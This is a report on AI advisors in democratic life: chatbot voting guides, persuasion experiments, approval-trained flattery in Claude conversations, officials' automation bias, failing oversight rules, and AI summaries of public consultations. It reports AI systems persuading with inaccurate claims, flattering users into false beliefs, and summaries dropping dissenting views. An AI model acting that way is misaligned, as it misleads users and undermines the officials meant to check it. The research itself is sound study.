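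Some developers have built voting guides on top of these models. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that such guides were recommending parties that were not on the ballot. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude, and its maker took it offline. The interior minister's answers to a member of parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), show that he had no figures on how many people had used the guides and that no Dutch authority had the power to act against an unreliable one. Voters could stop using such a guide if they noticed it was unreliable. The European Union's AI Act treats systems used to influence people's votes as high-risk, but the Netherlands was still drafting the law to enforce it.

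### How many voters ask

Most evidence on how many people take voting advice from AI is about what they intend to do. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a Dutch survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for such advice, and another 18.6% said they might. Only 5.9% of those aged 55 and over thought it likely. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, put the overall figure at about one in ten.

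More people use chatbots to read up on politics than to choose a party. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. Chatbots have many more users now, so that figure is probably too low for elections in 2026.

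Chatbots could affect a close election even if they swayed few voters. If one in ten Dutch voters asked a chatbot which party to vote for, and one in five of those chose a different party because of its answer, 2% of votes would change. That is equivalent to three seats in the Dutch parliament, and less than half a percentage point separated the two largest parties in the October 2025 election.

### Conversations designed to persuade

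The Dutch and Danish researchers tested what chatbots recommend, but not whether anyone follows the advice. Experiments on persuasion come closer to testing that. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model instructed to move them toward a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

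People who talked with the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted their views by almost 12 points more than the control group. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

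| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information added little to persuasion, even though much of the public worry about political AI is about messages tailored to individuals. Choosing among replies raised the effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI is not limited to companies with the largest models.

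In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Among about 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect was presumably smaller in the United States because most Americans had already settled their views of Harris and Trump.

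Most people whose views shift on a scale stay on the same side, so a 10-point shift does not mean that 10% of people would change their vote. The participants were also paid and had few distractions. It is less clear whether chatbots persuade better than ordinary campaigning. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than earlier research had for video advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two in one experiment, and a Claude 3.7 Sonnet chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement. That is a fairer comparison, though it covered only three issues and a model that is now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaded people better than skilled humans did in written conversations.

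AI systems can affect people's actions as well as their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked with an AI system and then decided whether to sign a petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step of signing, and still found sizable effects.

Hackenburg and Lin both traced most of the persuasion to facts and evidence, not psychological tricks. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Being persuaded by evidence is normally a sign that people are thinking for themselves, but it is a weaker sign here because the models chose facts to win an argument, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses his test, and nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes. Some of the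 claims were also false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in Lin's experiments the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Researchers instructed all these models to persuade. A chatbot that someone consults before an election normally has no such instruction, so the experiments measure what an advisor could do if its developer, or a campaign that paid for it, used it to persuade voters, probably without telling them.

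### Conversations that users approve of

A chatbot may be biased even if nobody gives it a political goal. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the paper lists the other two under Anthropic, which makes Claude.

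They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment. If she is short of time and asks it to write her comment to the planning authority, it might submit something she doesn't believe. They don't count deference alone as disempowerment, or the loss of a skill that she no longer needs.

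Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on such a short scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

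Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions was even rarer. The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a false belief. This is probably an underestimate, because people don't usually return to a chatbot to report that it misled them.

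Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 5% of conversations about society and culture, the category closest to politics, but in under 1% of those about software. The most common cause of distorted beliefs was flattering agreement with something the user already thought. An advisor like this would make each voter surer of her existing opinion, even when that opinion rests on a mistake, rather than pull voters toward one party. If a town's voters all used such advisors, they would be slower to notice that they had chosen badly.

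Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more approval than average. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, training on approval biases the advisor, because it is rewarded for pleasing the listener while her interest is in learning the truth. She is unlikely to allow for this bias because she likes the answers it distorts.

### Choosing and comparing advisors

Voters have defenses that the judge in the courtroom example lacks. They can choose their advisors, drop one that misleads them, and consult several. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that additional advisors generally bring out more information when each can investigate anything. If the defense could order its own tests, it would clear the 30 innocent people whom the prosecutor's test incriminated, and convictions would fall from 60 to 30.

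Comparing AI advisors works only if they differ. All four chatbots in the Dutch test tended toward the same two parties, so a voter who asked a second one would often have received the same wrong answer and trusted it more. The problem would be worse if a single provider's model advised millions of people. Comparing answers also takes effort, and people often accept wrong answers from AI systems without checking.

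There is good evidence that chatbots can leave voters better informed. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did. This held across several models, issues and instructions. Chatbots can also correct errors through persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a model talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

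A voter who uses a chatbot to learn about the parties is in a stronger position than one who asks it to pick a party for her. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, draws this distinction in an interview with Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. He says that users of Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting guide, often click at random when they don't understand a statement, and that a chatbot can explain the terms. In his research, people without a university education were especially likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed. Feeling informed is weaker evidence of learning than the knowledge gains Luettgau measured, particularly since people also rate flattering answers highly. But if the chatbot explains the terms and the guide matches the voter to a party, she can still trace the result to her own answers.

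The explanations could still be slanted, and developers have tried different ways to prevent this. In the Netherlands, Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a chatbot that explains election statements using only answers written by researchers, which limits what it can discuss. Wahl.Chat, built for the German election of February 2025, generates its answers with AI but draws them from party manifestos. It attributes each claim to the party that made it and tells the user when a party has no stated position. Its founder, Michel Schimpf, admits that a determined user can still push it into biased answers, though that user would know they had caused the bias.

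## Officials who decide on AI advice

Ministers depend on advice more than voters do. They sign decisions every week on files that other people have read for them, while a voter decides once every few years and can ignore her chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues treat politicians' growing reliance on AI advice as a sign that people have lost influence, but whether it is one depends on how much the politicians still decide for themselves.

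### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

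In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. The boss learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favorite and she accepts it, because choosing without information could turn out much worse. His recommendation therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

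Suppose a minister formally decides every file but knows only 5% of them well enough to judge. Her AI advisor can judge 95% of the files, and whether it can judge a given file is independent of whether she can. She decides 5% of the files herself, and the advisor settles 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Neither can judge the remaining 5%, and those files do not go ahead.

How much a minister should mind losing real authority to an AI advisor depends on how often it would choose what she would have chosen. If they would agree 90% of the time, she gets the outcome she wants in about 86% of the files and approves something she would have rejected in another 9%. An advisor that knew only half the files would settle about 48% of them, but she would get the outcome she wanted in only 48%. The better advisor takes over most of her real authority but gives her far more of what she wants, so a minister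 who cared only about results would keep it. But if its recommendations drifted until they matched her wishes only half the time, she would get what she wanted in 50% of the files instead of 86%, and she could discover this only from the few she read.

She will probably read fewer files as the advisor improves. Reading a file helps her only if its outcome would otherwise have differed from what she wanted. That is true of 55% of files with the weaker advisor and 14.5% with the stronger one, so an hour of reading helps her about a quarter as much as it did before. Oversight can decline in this way without anyone being lazy. Aghion and Tirole add that a boss with many subordinates has less time to check each of them, and that she is more likely to approve a proposal unread when the decision is urgent.

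They also give a reason for bosses to accept this. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a boss can gain from being too busy to interfere. This reason is much weaker for AI advisors, because a language model will read the next file just as thoroughly after a minister has rejected its last ten recommendations.

Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a boss overrules subordinates is a misleading measure of their real authority when they don't bother to propose what the boss would refuse. The count would also mislead outsiders about an AI advisor that had learned to predict which drafts the minister would sign. Aghion and Tirole suggest court rulings as another source of evidence, since judges sometimes have to establish who had effective control.

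### The Secretary and the 10,000 pages

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required him to hold a "full hearing" first. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and knew only what his employees had told him. A lower court struck out the allegation.

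In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated a claim by livestock market agencies that the Secretary of Agriculture had decided their case without weighing the evidence himself. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes compared the Secretary's duty to a judge's and wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could still take, sift and analyze testimony, but whoever made the decision had to weigh the evidence himself. The Court did not find that the Secretary had failed to do so, but sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove it.

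The Secretary then testified that he had dipped from time to time into the record, which contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics, all gathered before he took office. He had also read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and had discussed the case with officials of the department's Bureau of Animal Industry. The bureau drafted 180 findings, and he signed them after changing a few of the rates. He described the order as "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

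When the case returned in 1938, the Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and said that courts should not probe his mental processes if he had given a proper hearing. It struck down his order because the bureau had in effect prosecuted the agencies and then written the findings against them, without giving the agencies a chance to answer. The agencies saw the findings only when the order was final.

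The dispute continued over more than half a million dollars in fees that a court had impounded. The Secretary issued a new order, and at the trial the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the new order and ruled that he, like a judge, should not have had to answer such questions. Thirty years later, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, the Court allowed an exception when there is a strong showing of bad faith.

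American officials in such cases therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but the people affected can rarely find out whether they did. If a language model had drafted the 180 findings and the Secretary had read its summary instead of consulting the bureau, he could probably have defended himself in the same way. The 1938 ruling protects people better because it does not depend on whether the official considered the evidence. The people affected see the draft and have every reason to look for mistakes. But Hughes limited these duties to proceedings that resemble a trial, so they don't cover most of what a minister signs.

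The Secretary's changes to the rates are better evidence of his real authority than how much he read. The government's lawyers told the Court that he had changed three of the most important items in the schedule. The recommendation had not settled the matter, because he could recognize that it was wrong and did correct it.

### A letter that nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer in Hobart typed some details into a program that produced letters from templates. The resulting letter accepted a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as including interest. The officer had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich paid the lump sum on the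 due date. In May 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already waived it and could not decide again. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the judge who first heard the case disagreed, finding no sign that an authorized officer had deliberated about the request. On appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges accepted that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but two of them still ruled against Pintarich. According to Accountants Daily, they held that the office had made no decision because there had been no "mental process" of reaching a conclusion. Campbell's *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018) reports that the High Court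 refused to hear a further appeal that October because it had too little prospect of success.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He pointed out that Pintarich had no reason to suspect the letter was a mistake, and that people can make decisions without explicit thought, or decisions that don't match their intentions. He also argued that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with technology, since computers were starting to do work that had once required a human mind.

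The majority's test released the government from its own letter and left a taxpayer with the cost, even though refusing to count a program's output as a decision might seem to protect human control. An agency that sent out AI-written approvals unread could use the same argument to withdraw the ones it regretted. The test is also easy to pass. If the officer had glanced at the letter and thought it looked fine, he would probably have made a decision, but he would hardly have had more control over what the letter said.

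His position also shows that an official can have formal authority without knowing it. He believed he needed a superior's approval to waive more than $75,000, but the law allowed him to waive the entire sum. Some Australian statutes take the opposite approach to the majority's. Under social security law, for instance, the responsible Secretary can arrange for a computer program to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. This gives citizens a decision they can rely on and an official to appeal against, but the official has formal authority over outcomes that nobody considered.

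### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. An organization might avoid this rule by having a person sign whatever the computer recommends. The credit agency SCHUFA gives German lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who could not get credit because of his score. He asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and wanted the data erased. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision.

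In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected the view that only the lender's refusal counts as the decision. It was the court's first interpretation of the rule on automated decisions, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan almost every time a score was too low. The Court of Justice also worried that applicants would have less protection if only the refusal counted, because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how the score worked.

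The case went back to the German court in Wiesbaden, which had to consider whether German law created a valid exception. In February 2025 the Court of Justice extended people's protection by ruling that they can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. That case concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated assessment had led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month.

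Of the three courts, the Court of Justice came closest to asking who had real authority. It looked at what usually happens after a lender receives a score, regardless of who has the right to make the loan. Under that approach, an AI advisor that settled 90% of a benefits office's cases would often count as the decision-maker, even if an official signed each one. But the Court gave no threshold for "strongly", and the rule covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to a minister who signs an AI-drafted regulation for a whole industry.

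### Catching wrong recommendations

Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed boss always recognizes a bad recommendation. In experiments, many people accept an AI system's wrong answer even when they are able to check it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. These participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

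In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer without examining it. In further experiments, people worked under time pressure, or were paid for correct answers and told immediately how they had done. These changes affected overall accuracy, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered it.

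Ministers have more at stake than people solving puzzles, and more expertise. They also get worse feedback, since the effects of a regulation may take years to appear. Expertise does not seem to stop people from accepting wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received error-free suggestions. Since only half of their cases came with wrong suggestions, the drop in their scores on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

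The evidence on civil servants is more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more willing to follow advice that fitted ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, but the civil servants showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect that the civil servants were wary because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That suggests officials can learn to be skeptical, though the advice in these experiments was a simple prediction, without the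 fluent argument a language model writes for each recommendation.

Deferring to an AI advisor can still be sensible. With the gains and losses in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people would do as well with a chatbot as without it if it were right only 37.5% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would do 23 points better on average. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement, but its officials would miss most of the errors the chatbot still made.

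### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments usually respond to the risk of bad AI advice by requiring a person to check it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan criticized this response in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies. Some require a human to make the final decision, and others require that a human be able to override the algorithm. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make matters worse. They let a government adopt a system it would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable or controversial, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. When an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

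*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives another reason why the blame falls on the official. An official knows that misusing her authority could damage her career, and this affects how she uses it. An AI system has no career to damage, so the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of its choices. In a ministry, the person who bears them is often an official who signed a recommendation she had no time to judge.

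Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it. Under this standard, a general instruction to be careful would not be enough. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The Pakistani doctors had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but many still missed the planted errors.

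A drawback of Green's proposal is that officials also make mistakes without algorithms, and they keep making them while the agency waits for proof. But his standard can be met without perfect oversight. It requires somebody to test whether an official with the system and the proposed safeguards does better than the official alone, including on the cases where the system is wrong.

### AI in ministries

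Albania has gone furthest, at least nominally, in giving an AI system public office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, which began as an assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. Rama promised that it would gradually take over the awarding of public contracts and make them free of corruption. However, a presidential decree had made Rama formally responsible for setting up and running Diella. The government's information technology agency built the system with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders.

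Although the arrests do not show that Diella awarded any contract wrongly, they do show why the person with the title may be the wrong one to watch. The people who write the criteria for a tender, choose the data and maintain the software can influence who wins without signing anything. If Diella's recommendations settled contracts, the people who could change its instructions would hold part of the real authority.

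The US Department of Transportation has used Google's Gemini to draft regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and that its general counsel had told staff Gemini could produce a draft in 20 minutes. A presenter at a staff demonstration said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department had already used it on a still-unpublished aviation rule. The general counsel said the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect ones. Some employees worried about errors in rules that keep aircraft and pipelines safe.

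A draft is only a proposal, and American agencies normally have to publish proposed rules and respond to comments. That gives outsiders a chance to respond, which the Kansas City agencies lacked in 1933. It works less well if officials have too little time for each rule to tell good objections from bad ones, and the 30-day target creates the kind of urgency that leads the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model to approve proposals unread.

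A project at the Department of Housing and Urban Development was faster still. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations that the law did not require. The housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. One official working eight-hour days would have had less than five minutes to read each section. Employees could correct the tool's conclusions, and one said that it had made several errors, including misreading the law. Someone was evidently checking its work, but we can't tell from a few reported corrections how many errors the reviewers missed.

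### Time, competence and the power to refuse

Officials can check AI advice well under the right conditions, some of which are easy to arrange. People judge better if they form their own view first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, and showed them an AI system's assessment either before or after they made their own. Wrong assessments misled people more when they saw them before judging. A ministry could have officials write down a provisional decision on a sample of files before opening the AI's recommendation.

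A minister can check whether her advisor can be trusted by reading a random sample of its files. Suppose it makes a bad recommendation in one file out of 50. If she reads 50 files, she has a 64% chance of coming across at least one bad recommendation. But if she recognizes only one in five, about the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, her chance of noticing any falls to 18%. Having more time to read doesn't help her much if she can't tell good advice from bad.

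That ability can fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Still, an official who stopped drafting regulations five years ago may well be worse at spotting flaws in a draft now.

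Airports test security screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners catch. A ministry could similarly add false recommendations to the AI advice its officials review, as long as it removed them before they took effect. Counting how many the officials rejected would show whether they reject bad advice, which an acceptance rate does not show.

Even an official who cannot judge a whole file can sometimes use her authority to demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which some projects would do serious harm and the subordinate's information can be verified. An uninformed boss can then refuse to approve any project until the subordinate proves it is not one of the harmful ones. A minister could likewise reject any AI-drafted safety rule that comes without a list of the existing protections it removes, and have someone check the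 list. The model that drafted the rule should not do the checking. DeBardeleben, writing about scientific computing, recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only approver and auditor. The Supreme Court objected to a similar arrangement when the bureau that had prosecuted the livestock agencies also wrote the findings against them.

None of this helps an official who is under pressure to accept the advice. From 2014, Polish job centers used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. They lacked the time to look into each case, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed the result. If an office requires clerks to explain in writing why they rejected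 a program's result, but not why they accepted it, they will rarely reject it, even when they see that it is wrong.

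## AI systems that summarize what the public wants

An official can read her whole briefing and still know little of what the public said, because software or staff have already condensed the responses. The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a government team that builds AI tools, has developed Consult to sort these responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* describes another tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute. In the United States, *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) lists comment-processing tools at the departments of Justice, Energy and the Interior.

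### From comments to a page

An office first collects the comments and decides which ones count. People who never heard of the consultation are missing from the start, while organized campaigns can send thousands of near-identical letters. Of the 9,438 comments Kim and colleagues gathered on two proposed American rules, they set aside 6,923 as near-duplicates. Keeping one copy of each letter reduces a campaign by thousands of people to a single comment, but keeping every copy lets any group with a long mailing list outnumber everyone else.

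Software then groups the comments, usually by turning each into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. Someone has to choose the number of groups. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, sorted Canadians' answers about trust in AI. Statistical tests first indicated 15 groups, but the groups changed too much when he repeated the sorting on parts of the data, so he settled on seven.

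Next, a person or a language model names each group. A label such as "concerns about cost" could cover both passengers who think bus fares are too high and taxpayers who think subsidies are too high. The office then chooses which groups to mention and often leaves out small ones.

The last step is wording the summary. In Mahajan's example, "AI will destroy the teaching profession" becomes "concerns about job displacement", which is accurate but much less alarming. Exact words can also matter legally. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on American regulations, found that agencies rewriting a provision adopt commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time, so a paraphrase can remove a sentence the agency would have used.

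A model may also add things that nobody said. *DOCKET* tested what language models propose when asked how a rule should change. The models mostly repeated points that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely those of labor unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to write as one of them. The models were writing comments rather than summarizing them, but if a summarizer fills a gap with the model's default views, the addition will probably favor groups that agencies already hear from.

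### Two groupings of the same comments

Suppose a town asks residents how to improve its high street and gets 100 comments, each with one request. An analyst could count the specific requests or combine them into broader themes:

| Request | Comments | Broader theme | Comments in theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parking | 32 | Parking | 32 |
| More frequent buses | 22 | Better buses | 40 |
| Cheaper bus fares | 18 | Better buses | 40 |
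| Cycle lanes | 15 | Walking and cycling | 28 |
| Wider pavements | 13 | Walking and cycling | 28 |

A summary that counts specific requests would report that residents most want parking, while one that groups requests into broader themes would report that they most want better buses. Both are accurate. One reason to count specific requests is that the town can build a car park, but it can't improve the buses without choosing between frequency and fares. However, counting those two requests separately hides how many people want the town to spend its money on buses.

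The grouping also determines which changes of mind an official can see. If ten of the people who wanted more frequent buses came to prefer cheaper fares, the count for frequent buses would fall from 22 to 12 and the count for cheaper fares would rise from 18 to 28, but the broader theme would stay at 40. A council that saw only the broader themes might keep adding buses that people could not afford to ride.

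Consult generates a long list of themes, and the policy team running the consultation adds, edits or removes some before the software sorts the responses. The team knows the subject well, but it often works for the department whose plan the public is commenting on, and may prefer themes that make the plan look popular.

### How accurately Consult sorts responses

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to know whether Consult could handle the replies to its proposed reform of disability benefits. The Incubator for AI had 125 people review 87,738 responses to 17 questions. It measured agreement between Consult and the reviewers with a score from 0 to 1 that falls when Consult misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer assigns three themes to a response and Consult finds two of them and adds no others, the score is 0.8.

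Consult's average agreement score with a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%. Consult did equally well for people with and without disabilities.

However, the reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, and a reviewer who just accepted them gave Consult a perfect score. The median review took 19 seconds. The test therefore can't show how often people would have chosen the same themes on their own. On replies sent through a campaign website, Consult scored only about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a follow-up with one reviewer per response, it scored 0.86 on similar replies. Much of the increase probably came from how the reviewers worked.

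When reviewers did make changes, they added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed points more often than it invented them. They also marked 4.5% of responses, about 3,200, as making a point that no listed theme covered. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI summaries of parliamentary debates, where differences between parties came mainly from leaving speakers out, not from misstating their views.

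On average, their changes moved a theme by only half a place in the ranking of the most common themes. This calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. The evaluation is good evidence that Consult puts common themes in roughly the right order, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. It didn't test the report that officials write afterward.

### Views that summaries leave out

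For its national AI strategy, Canada's government collected 64,600 responses from 11,383 people, sorted them with several language models and human reviewers, and used the results to draft summaries. For two of these summaries, each six sentences long, Mahajan measured how close in meaning every participant's answer was to the nearest summary sentence. He classified participants as excluded if their similarity score was more than one standard deviation below average.

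By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. We can learn little about the summaries from these figures, because about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls that far below its average. The differences between groups are more informative. The summaries excluded 88% of a group that distrusted technology companies and their oversight, and 79% of a group that criticized technology in schools, but nobody in a group that wanted training for the digital economy.

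Mahajan concludes that the summaries filtered out dissent, but his results include exceptions. The education summary covered almost everyone in a group labeled as skeptical of AI in education, while the trust summary missed half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation, a fairly moderate demand. The trust summary also included a sentence reporting strong skepticism. Mahajan accepts that a low score may reflect a fair generalization, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of exclusion. Because people helped produce the summaries, and he had no version written without AI for comparison, the study can't show how much of the loss was due to AI.

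Short answers scored lower, and answers in confident, demanding language scored higher. Among people who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the threshold both times, almost three times as many as expected by chance. This may be because some people write in a way that summaries tend to miss. It could also be because some people reject AI altogether, which would be an unusual view on both topics.

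*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models without human editors. The researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most others'. All the models they compared were worse at representing people who thought it did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The scores came from a model trained to imitate human ratings, which it matched only moderately well, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

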